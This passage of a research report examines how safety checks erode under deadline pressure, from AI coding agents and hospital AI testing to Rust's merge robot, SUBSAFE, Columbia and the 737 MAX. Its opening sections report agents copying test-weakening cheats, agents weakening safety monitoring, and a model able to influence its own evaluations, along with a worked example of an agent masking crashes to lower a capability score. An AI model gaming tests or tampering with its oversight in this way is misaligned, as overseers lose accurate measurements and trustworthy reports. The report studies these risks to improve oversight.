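Permission alone can't explain the cheating either, because agents also copied cheats that had failed review. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The agents seem to have picked up from the record both a way to cheat and a sense that cheating was allowed.

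Imitation with permission describes these agents' behavior better than normalization of deviance does. Vaughan described a slow change over years of safe flights, whereas most of these agents cheated after seeing one accepted cheat, without ever learning whether it had done any harm. The effect also faded quickly. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 7 percentage points (39 against 32 percent).

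However, a code repository lasts longer than a conversation. If a team merges a cheat, later agents can find it there next to a passing build, much as Vaid's agents found cheats in the shared record. Vaid did not test whether cheating persists longer in a repository.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the automatic check had accepted a cheat. When the record included one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

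Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in a real company. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another group found Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setup.

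### Human review when output doubles

Human reviewers are supposed to catch what the tests miss, and agents give them more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted did not rise.

The constant revert rate is evidence against the idea that quality must collapse when people produce code faster. But at a constant rate, doubling the number of changes also doubles the number of reverts, so a team that used to revert 20 out of 1,000 changes would now revert 40 out of 2,000. Reverts also reflect only the problems that somebody noticed. If an agent weakens a test, the build still passes and nobody has an obvious reason to undo the change, possibly for years.

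Other evidence is less reassuring. In the October study by Milanese and colleagues, the median agent-supported pull request changed 93 lines of Java code, compared with 52 for the median human one, yet agent-supported pull requests were merged after 0.6 hours and human ones after 9.7. Many of these projects are small, so the person who merged the change may have been directing the agent and may already have known what the change contained. But a fast merge leaves little time for a second person to review it. Milanese and colleagues also cite a study of projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor, in which the gain in speed was temporary but the increase in code complexity and automated warnings lasted.

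AI reviewers could do some of the reviewing. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on short tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the realistic ones. Vaid's reviewer, which rejected nearly every cheat, also worked on short problems. So AI reviewers seem least reliable on large changes, which are also the ones a hurried person would most like to hand over.

### Models that work on their own evaluations

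AI developers use the same agents to build and repair their safety tests. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure "under time pressure." It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could use such access to influence the tests that measure it. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, based on its assessments of the capabilities and alignment of earlier models and of Opus 4.6 during development.

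The evidence from earlier models is useful because Opus 4.6 could not have affected it. The evidence about Opus 4.6 is partly circular if any of it came from infrastructure that the model helped repair. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the practice, which outsiders would probably not have discovered otherwise. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

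An agent can also spoil an evaluation without any hidden goal. Suppose a dangerous-capability evaluation has 100 tasks, and a score below 60 percent rules out the capability. The software crashes on 15 tasks, and the model solves 55 of the other 85, or about 65 percent. An agent told to get the evaluation running might change the software to count each crash as a failure. The evaluation then finishes without errors and gives a score of 55 percent, below the threshold. A researcher whose results are due that afternoon could easily accept the score without asking what happened to the 15 tasks.

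## Testing at organizations that deploy AI models

AI developers test their models without knowing everything that customers will do with them. Organizations that use the models, often called deployers, therefore have to find out for themselves whether a model works in their setting. A deployer might be a hospital that predicts which patients will get worse, a bank whose chatbot answers questions about overdrafts, or a software firm that builds a model into its product. Deployers also face delivery pressure, because a competitor may already offer the same feature. Hospitals are the best-studied deployers.

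### What deployers need to test

A model that is accurate at one hospital may do badly at another with different patients, equipment or record-keeping. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a computer scientist described models that could not recognize the same condition in images from a different scanner. Deployers therefore need to test accuracy on their own data and compare it across groups of patients or customers, because a good average can hide a high error rate in one group.

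Organizations that deploy AI models also have to look for harmful outputs that the developer had no reason to test for. A developer's evaluations may cover biological weapons, but they won't reveal that a bank's chatbot quotes last year's fees or that a hospital's chatbot tells patients to stop taking a medicine.

The deployer has to test again whenever the supplier changes the model. If the deployer reaches the model over the internet, an update leaves the deployer's code the same, so continuous integration doesn't trigger the tests. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, but usually only until they retire it, which gives the deployer a deadline it did not choose. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a firm that always wants the newest model may have to repeat its whole evaluation every few months.

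### Why these tests are hard to keep

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a release gate that requires every test to pass is unreliable. Suppose a firm sells software that writes up doctors' visits, and the model leaves out an allergy in 1 percent of notes. If the firm tests 50 visits before each release and requires every note to be correct, the gate will fail about 40 percent of the time even when nothing has changed. The programmers will soon learn to rerun it, as they do with flaky tests.

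Setting a limit on the error rate makes more sense, but it takes many more runs. The firm could block a release if more than 8 of 500 notes leave out an allergy. This rule would raise a false alarm about 7 percent of the time and would catch a doubling of the error rate only two times in three. With 2,000 notes and a limit of 28, the false alarm rate would fall to about 3 percent, and the firm would catch a doubling about 97 percent of the time.

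A clinician who spends three minutes on each note would need 100 hours to check 2,000 of them, so firms often have another AI model do the grading. If 1 percent of notes leave out an allergy, and the grader catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 2 percent of the good notes, it will flag 2.9 percent of all notes. The true error rate might then double to 2 percent just as the grader's supplier releases a better version that wrongly flags only 1 percent of good notes. The firm's dashboard would show a slight improvement, with 2.8 percent of notes flagged, although twice as many notes leave out an allergy.

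The firm can avoid this by keeping a set of notes that people have graded and testing each new grader on it. But this work is easy to postpone because the dashboard looks fine without it.

### What hospitals report

Most of the national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that about 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of getting worse. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent for bias.

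Those two figures seem to include only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) separates these hospitals from those that had tested just a few.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
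| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least a few models after deployment | Not asked | 79% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after deployment | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that test any of their AI models barely changed, but more hospitals now test most of the models they use, so testing has grown nationally rather than eroded. In 2024, 15 percent of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy testing, which seems to leave only about 3 percent that said they tested nothing. The "don't know" answers are a bad sign in themselves, because the survey was meant to be filled in by the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

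I would treat the increase with some caution. Hospitals were reporting on themselves, as Ontario's did with the surgical checklist. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024, and those that neglect testing may have been less willing to answer. A large hospital chain can also shift the national figures by adopting one policy at all its hospitals. Chang and colleagues think this partly explains some big jumps in the use of AI, and it could also have affected the testing figures.

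Hospitals also seem to test least in the areas where use is growing fastest. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of these hospitals using predictive AI rose from 36 to 61 percent for billing and from 51 to 67 percent for scheduling. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using models to automate billing were less likely to test locally than hospitals using them to predict inpatient risks. Nong and colleagues suspected that hospitals wrongly see administrative tools as safer.

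Generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes, has spread even faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 percent of hospitals used it in 2025. Use of generative AI tools built into hospitals' electronic records roughly doubled, from 31.5 percent of hospitals in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025.

Some hospitals adopted generative AI without having thoroughly tested their older predictive models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that a third of the hospitals with predictive models did not test most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after deployment. Of that third, 28 percent were already using generative AI. Richwine and colleagues give no testing rates for generative tools in 2025,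 though the survey now includes questions about them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days, so hospitals want to catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

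In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. It missed 67 percent of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552) and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

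Epic had reported much better results, with scores of 0.76 to 0.83 compared with Michigan's 0.63. The scores use the usual measure, which is the chance that a model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But a doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

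The supplier's test was therefore weak from the start, much like the shuttle's leak check, and hospitals that relied on it did not know how well their alarm worked. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found a score of 0.65, with scores at individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. But Epic's more general model for predicting deterioration scored 0.79, almost exactly what the company had reported. A supplier's figures can be right, but a hospital has no good way to tell which ones are without testing.

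Alerts can also become a burden when the patient population changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients, but sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after tired nurses complained that there were too many. No test had detected the problem. The pause was a deliberate decision made for a reason, so it doesn't count as erosion.

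In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned it. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and scored higher at every site. The study did not examine whether the new version saved lives.

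Hospitals still need to test the new version locally. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to send an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss more cases. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

A hospital's own test can also mislead, depending on what it counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of the model scored 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. The lower score is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Both scores are correct, so a hospital in a hurry to launch could truthfully report the higher one.

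More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it locally and found that it worked acceptably, while others may have left it on without testing it.

### Missing checks and eroded checks

Much of the evidence about hospitals concerns checks that never existed, so it doesn't show erosion. In 21 interviews with clinicians, computer scientists and other experts, Owens and colleagues found no well-funded, structured plan for maintaining AI tools, even at large academic hospitals. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic medical center told them that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything." The hospital then decided to check each model at least once a year.

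This is compatible with 79 percent of hospitals saying they evaluate or monitor models after deployment, because one check a year would count. But problems can last a long time between checks. One interviewee had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

Delivery pressure may explain some of these missing checks. Interviewees said that people in the field know about the models' flaws but fear being "left behind" by other institutions. Owens and colleagues also suggest that hospitals have a legal reason not to check, since they are not always liable for harm they didn't know about. The interviewees were a small group, recruited partly through one another, so their views may not be typical.

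Unclear responsibility may also contribute. In 2024, 74 percent of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues liken this to best practice in banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors are each supposed to check the bank's models, though the comparison doesn't show how many banks do this. Having several groups works if each has its own job, but if four groups share one job, each can assume that another has done it.

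There is some evidence of erosion in which a model passes its tests but the results gradually stop being true. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large health care organization while their models and alert settings stayed the same. All four drifted away from their original test results. Their risk estimates usually became inaccurate first, so that a "20 percent risk" no longer meant that about 20 in 100 such patients would have the problem. The drift was associated more with changes in how staff recorded data and how quickly it arrived than with changes in the patients. Missing or late data gave an early warning that a hospital can measure without waiting for patient outcomes. The study covered only four systems at one organization, so it can't show how common this drift is.

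The national surveys don't show whether a missing check was dropped or never existed. In its latest questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks what share of a hospital's models have been evaluated, but not when, or whether the hospital later stopped evaluating them. If 63 of 100 hospitals test most of their models one year and 71 do the next, 8 may have started, or 20 may have started and 12 stopped.

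Researchers could learn more by following the same hospitals from year to year, but they would also need data on individual models. A hospital that tests all five of its models and then buys five more without testing them will go from "all" to "some," although it hasn't dropped any tests. To identify erosion, researchers would need the date each model went into use, the dates and results of its tests, the version tested, and a record of who ended the testing and why.

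Certification could make hospitals keep records of their AI testing. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for AI that covers monitoring and validation of safety performance, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The hospitals that volunteer will probably be the ones that already test their models, so their records would be weak evidence about testing at other hospitals.

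## Designs that have kept tests in force in software and hazardous industries

Good records can show that a check has lapsed, but somebody still has to stop work, and that is hard for a person with a deadline. Some organizations have therefore taken the decision away from that person by automating it, tying it to a number or a date, or giving it to an office that isn't responsible for the schedule.

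### Rust's merge robot

The Rust programming language project forbids anyone to merge changes into its main code by hand. According to rustc-dev-guide's *Testing with CI*, a bot called bors queues each approved change. When the change's turn comes, bors combines it with the latest main code, runs the full test suite on the result, and merges it only if everything passes.

Testing the combination matters because two changes that work separately can fail when merged. Suppose one programmer renames the function that stops an infusion pump, while another adds code that calls it by its old name. Both changes pass their own tests, but the merged program doesn't work.

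Graydon Hoare, who wrote bors in 2013, explained the idea behind it in a blog post, *Not Rocket Science Rule* (graydon2, 2014). About 12 years earlier, he and some colleagues had built a system that kept a copy of their code that always passed its tests. Because the system was automatic, there was "no chance anyone would rush to commit something sloppy." He was dismayed that other teams used continuous integration only to learn quickly that their shared code was broken, when they could have prevented the break.

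The rule makes a failed test much harder to ignore, but it slows merging considerably. A full run takes about two hours and bors tests one merge at a time, so Rust can complete only about ten merges a day. The main repository received 10,483 pull requests in 2025, or 29 a day (Kobzol, 2026, *My Rust contributions in 2025*).

Maintainers keep up by combining low-risk changes into a "rollup" and testing them together. But if each of ten changes has a 5 percent chance of failing, the rollup will fail about 40 percent of the time, and someone then has to find the faulty change and start again. Kobzol, who works on Rust's infrastructure, lists at least 17 rollups from 2025 that never merged, though some may have had problems other than a failed test.

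The wait can be longest when people are in the greatest hurry. In a forum thread, *Homu queue woes, and suggestions on how to fix them*, a contributor's plot showed that most approved changes had merged within a day or two, but as a major release approached, the slowest were taking about two weeks. Another participant begged the team not to give up the gate. Nobody had suggested it yet, but in their experience somebody always did. They proposed speeding up the build and testing changes in larger batches.

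Rust has kept the rule for about 13 years. The project finished moving to a rewritten version of the robot, bors, by January 2026, according to Rust Blog's *Infrastructure Team 2025 Q4 Recap and Q1 2026 Plan* (2026). Rust Blog's *Infrastructure Team 2026 Q2 Recap and Q3 Plan* (2026) reports that the team has since sped up bors, which now takes one minute instead of 30 to check whether a change can merge.

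Uber has used a similar gate under more commercial pressure. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan et al., 2019) reports that during one week before the gate was introduced, the main code for Uber's iPhone apps passed its checks only 52 percent of the time. Afterwards it passed all the time. Uber's system predicts which waiting changes will probably succeed and starts testing them before their turn. *CI at Scale* (2025) reports that improvements to this system cut the 95th-percentile wait by 37 percent.

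Uber sped up its test gate without weakening it, which is probably the best way to keep people from demanding exceptions. But the evidence comes from the engineers who built the system, and it covers whether tests passed, not how many bugs reached customers.

A merge gate also can't prevent people from disabling tests. If a programmer disables a test and a reviewer approves the change, bors will merge it. *Rust-lang CI issues*, a list of the project's problems, acknowledges that the maintainers did not really know which tests ran or whether the system was skipping important ones. Kobzol's work in 2025 included a report that compares test results after each merge, which should make a missing test easier to notice.

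According to the same list, barely more than 50 percent of full test runs succeed. Some fail because of network trouble or a timeout, and the instruction in Rust Forge, the project's handbook, is to retry a rollup when that happens. Maintainers still have to judge which failures are real, so flaky tests remain a problem even with the robot.

### Google's limit on false alarms

Google turns off checks that its programmers find unhelpful. It adopted this approach after failing three times to introduce FindBugs, a static-analysis tool for Java, as *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes. In the first attempt, few engineers visited the dashboard of warnings. In the second, a company-wide repair week in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640. In the third, Google showed the warnings during code review, where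 false alarms made programmers lose confidence in the tool.

Its replacement, Tricorder, also shows warnings during code review, but fewer than 10 percent of a check's warnings must be "effective false positives," which Google defines as warnings after which the programmer took no useful action. A correct warning therefore counts as an effective false positive if nobody understands it, and an incorrect warning doesn't count if it leads someone to tidy up the code.

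Each warning has a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button. If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10 percent of "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team turns the check off until its authors improve it. The team has rarely had to turn one off permanently.

Complaints can also lead to a better check. In one case, programmers reported about once a week that a warning was wrong. The warning was right every time, but its wording confused them. The complaints stopped after the message was rewritten.

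Google sets a stricter standard for checks that stop code from compiling. These checks must never block correct code. Before turning one on, the team fixes every existing violation in the company's code, so nobody has to work through a backlog of old errors afterward. Once the check is on, programmers can't introduce new ones.

This design prevents the distrust that programmers develop when most warnings are useless. It also leaves the decision to disable a check to the Tricorder team rather than to the programmer who wants to finish a change. The team disables a check for a stated reason and expects the check to come back.

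In January 2018, Google's programmers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day, a ratio of around 5 percent. The true rate of unhelpful warnings may have been higher, because someone who ignores a warning clicks neither button. The article's first author initially chose the 10 percent limit "somewhat arbitrarily," though other companies use a similar figure.

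A more serious drawback is that the limit ignores how bad a bug would be. Suppose a check on an infusion pump's software gives 20 warnings a year, and one of them reveals a bug that could cause a fatal overdose. Google's rule would require turning the check off, although preventing a death is worth 19 wasted investigations. The rule suits Google because the company can usually repair an online service quickly and cheaply. According to the article, developers of aircraft and medical devices may need other tools.

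### Error budgets

Google also sets a failure limit, called an error budget, for entire services. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an online game that must answer 99.9 percent of requests correctly. If it gets a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failures. Once it exceeds that number, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

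People agree on the number in advance, so nobody has to argue for a delay on the day of a release. The rule also gives developers a reason to test, because a bug that reaches users can hold up their next feature. In Thurgood's example, if a code bug caused the service to exceed its budget, the team must work on reliability. This requirement should help a team escape the capability trap, in which people who are behind schedule keep taking time from upkeep.

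The length of the freeze depends on how a company defines the budget period. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* lets releases resume when the month resets, so a team that uses up its budget on the 30th might wait a day, while one that does so on the 2nd might wait four weeks. A rolling period avoids this difference, but one bad day can then stop releases for a whole month. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that "in practice, this may not be acceptable" and recommends that a team at least slow its releases drastically. This is a significant weakness because the worst outages are the most likely to lead to an exception.

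Thurgood's example also sends disagreements about the budget to the chief technology officer. That is better than letting the team that is behind schedule decide, but a chief technology officer usually has commercial goals too. In hypothetical examples from Google Cloud, reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget is used up and nobody has found the cause. This rule would give a team more room to keep releasing after a failure it understands.

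There is little evidence about how often companies enforce a freeze. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports that 46 percent of survey respondents used reliability targets of the kind an error budget requires, and that 40 percent of those had used them for a year or less. The share that stopped releases after missing a target was presumably smaller.

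Error budgets also trigger a response only after something has gone wrong for users, which is tolerable when a game fails to load but not when a single failure can kill people. In an article that USENIX, a computing association, published in December 2024, Google engineers wrote that some of the company's products can now lead to losses that must never occur, which leaves an error budget of zero.

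### Exemptions with a date

A safety rule with no exceptions can be impractical, so some organizations allow exceptions that expire. The Rust project lets some of the tools and documentation that accompany its compiler fail their tests temporarily, because repairing them can require a compiler change that has not merged yet. It stops allowing these failures a week before a release.

Aviation uses the same idea for broken equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a master minimum equipment list for each type of airliner, which sets out what may be out of service and under what conditions. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter but not looser. Many items must be repaired within 3, 10 or 120 days, starting the day after the fault is recorded. If a fault with a three-day limit is recorded on Monday, the airline has until the end of Thursday. After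 that, the plane can't fly until the airline repairs the item or gets an extension.

Nuclear plants have similar limits in their operating licenses. A typical plant has two emergency diesel generators, which power the safety systems if the outside supply fails. The table shows how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard limits for one common type of reactor apply when a generator fails at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

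| Deadline | What the plant must have done |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | Checked the power lines from outside, and then again every eight hours |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Confirmed that the other generator does not have the same fault |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Repaired the failed generator |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | If the repair is late, shut down the reactor |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | If the repair is still not finished, cooled the reactor down |

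If the second generator also fails, the plant has two hours to restore one of them before it must start shutting down. The time limit therefore depends on how much protection remains. Rasmussen worried that people don't notice when one of several defenses has failed, and this rule makes such a failure expensive within days.

A disabled software test usually has no such deadline, so it stays off if everyone forgets about it. This helps explain why developers re-enabled so few of the disabled tests that Kim and colleagues followed. If a plant's staff forget about a broken generator, the plant violates its license, and inspectors can find the violation in its logs. Microsoft's 30-day limit on suppressing flaky failures is partly similar, because the failures start blocking builds again after that.

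Extensions can erode the time limits on exemptions. The FAA lets many airlines extend the 3-day and 10-day limits themselves, as long as they notify the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has allowed some plants 14 days to repair a diesel generator instead of three, and it can briefly decline to enforce a limit if a shutdown would be riskier than continuing to operate. These exceptions may all be sensible, but a regulator should count them, because routine extensions weaken a limit.

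The list can also lead people to treat a symptom as the whole problem. In August 2008, mechanics in Madrid found that a temperature probe on a Spanair jet was heating up on the ground, when its heater should have been off. They disconnected the heater, as the minimum equipment list allowed, and released the plane. The pilots then forgot to extend the flaps for takeoff, the alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 people died. The heater and the alarm shared a relay, so one fault may have affected both, but investigators could not confirm this.

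It is hard to measure how much the time limits contribute to safety, because airlines and nuclear plants also have licensed operators, inspectors and backup equipment. The case for a time limit rests more on the reasoning that it makes delay eventually hurt the organization that benefits from delaying.

### SUBSAFE

Someone still has to decide when to grant an exemption and how long it lasts. For submarines, the US Navy gives these decisions to people outside the program trying to finish the vessel. It developed this system after the Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people on board.

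The Navy does not know exactly what happened to the submarine Thresher, but delivery pressure had affected at least one check. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work did not delay the ship, according to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). Fourteen percent of those joints were substandard. If the others were similar, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy believes that at least one joint burst and flooded the engine room.

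Less than two months later, the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The narrow scope makes it easier to insist on every requirement.

SUBSAFE separates three jobs. A program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and meeting the safety requirements. A technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow departures from them. A safety office audits the work. Before a submarine goes to sea for trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with representatives of the other two present. Any of the three can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem.

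The program also requires a signed record of each piece of work. Without one, the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done." Records alone could encourage checklist decay, so auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment and watch people work. Many of the designers and senior managers go on the sea trials, which gives them a strong personal reason to care whether the records are true.

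The separation was incomplete, at least in 2003. The safety office and the technical representative both belonged to the Navy's Undersea Warfare Directorate, and the head of that directorate certified submarines after major overhauls. But a different directorate, where Sullivan worked, had the final say over technical requirements.

The Navy lost far fewer submarines outside combat after SUBSAFE began. It lost 16 between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE certified. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, says that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the program's first 50 years.

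At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those 40 years. If better technology and training alone had halved that rate, it would still have expected about seven, and the chance of one or none would have been about 1 percent. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. But the calculation can't separate SUBSAFE's effect from that of other improvements, which may have more than halved the rate.

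The Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification when it was lost, five years after the Navy created the program. Sullivan testified that, as far as the evidence shows, SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. But a count of certified submarines leaves out some that the Navy was operating and had not yet certified.

SUBSAFE began to erode after two decades of success. The Navy ordered a review of the whole program in 1984 and made the safety office independent in 1985. Audits then found discrepancies, and a senior review group found that people had grown complacent and were starting to treat requirements as goals. The Challenger accident in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

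This episode may be better evidence for the design than the accident record, because the Navy found the drift and acted on it without first losing another submarine. Its annual training now includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Even so, Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he worried about having enough engineers to oversee the work after years of staff cuts. Budget cuts can take away an independent office's power without changing its formal authority.

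### Columbia and the 737 MAX

NASA was already studying the Navy's SUBSAFE program when it lost the shuttle Columbia. According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a joint NASA-Navy team began the study in August 2002 and issued an interim report in December. In January 2003, 40 people from the Navy spent a week at Kennedy Space Center to learn how NASA prepared and certified the shuttle. Columbia launched from there that same week, and foam hit its wing during the launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

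The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program controlled its own waivers from safety requirements and much of the safety staff's funding. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area, but managers did not pursue the requests, and the safety staff did not press them to do so. Unlike SUBSAFE's safety office, NASA's safety organization therefore lacked the power to stop the work.

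The shuttle program also had a deadline that did not halt flights when it passed. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit one of the boosters on another flight. Managers asked for an investigation by December, then moved the due date to after Columbia's planned landing, and the shuttle kept flying. A rule like the one for diesel generators would have grounded it once the December date passed.

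The FAA delegated checks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, the company it was regulating. The FAA can authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. This has advantages, since those employees know the aircraft well and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself. But the manufacturer's employees still work for a company that wants to sell the plane, and Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model.

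The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings caused it to do so repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

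Reviewers independent of Boeing could also have approved MCAS if they had received the same incomplete description, so independence alone might not have prevented the crashes. SUBSAFE guards better against incomplete descriptions because its auditors inspect the installed equipment as well as the paperwork, but they would still have needed to know that a system like MCAS deserved attention.

### How far the successes can be trusted

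Hindsight is a problem here too, because people study SUBSAFE for its clean record and Columbia and the 737 MAX for their fatal accidents. If ten safety programs each had a 10 percent chance of a spotless record by luck alone, the chance that at least one would have one is 65 percent, and that program would probably become famous.

The before-and-after evidence is more useful but scarce. Uber's main code started passing its tests, and the Navy lost submarines far less often than before. But both organizations probably made other changes in the same period because they had decided to take the problem seriously.

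Failures in the successful programs were also fairly easy to recognize. A pipe joint holds or leaks, a generator starts or doesn't, and a software test passes or fails. These designs would do little to fix a test that measures the wrong thing, like the shuttle's leak check.

SUBSAFE also had years to refine its criteria against a basic danger, water under pressure, that has not changed since 1963. The Navy still revised the criteria 37 times in 11 years before putting them into a manual, and it later had to adapt them to electronic steering controls. A program with less stable technology would have to revise its rules more often, and each revision would give people under delivery pressure a chance to weaken them.

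Above all, the Navy could accept delays. After Thresher sank, the Navy restricted how deep all its submarines could dive until it understood the loss. It was both the customer and the certifier, and no competitor could take its business, whereas an airline tired of waiting for the 737 MAX could buy from Airbus. Even Admiral Bowman, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, was cautious about how well its methods would transfer. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003), he suggested that NASA might benefit from some of the program's practices but did not prescribe a solution.

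Uber is the best evidence that a strict gate can stay in force in a competitive business whose product changes every day. But Uber was able to shorten the wait by buying computers and predicting which changes would pass. A company whose safety check takes weeks of expert work has a much harder time making the gate fast enough that nobody wants to bypass it.

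## Rules and practices meant to protect AI evaluations

In the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, the people who set the standards and the people who audit the work can each stop a submarine's certification. AI developers also have staff who review safety tests, but those reviewers mostly give advice, and the chief executive usually makes the final decision. Governments have begun to add rules, most of which concern what developers disclose. Only the European Union's rules suggest a minimum time for testing.

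### Review inside the companies

Anthropic described its internal review in the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One team tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and another wrote a separate report criticizing the methods and conclusions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safeguards the model needed. A separate critique makes a weak test more likely to be noticed, but the critics worked for the same company as the testers and faced the same launch date.

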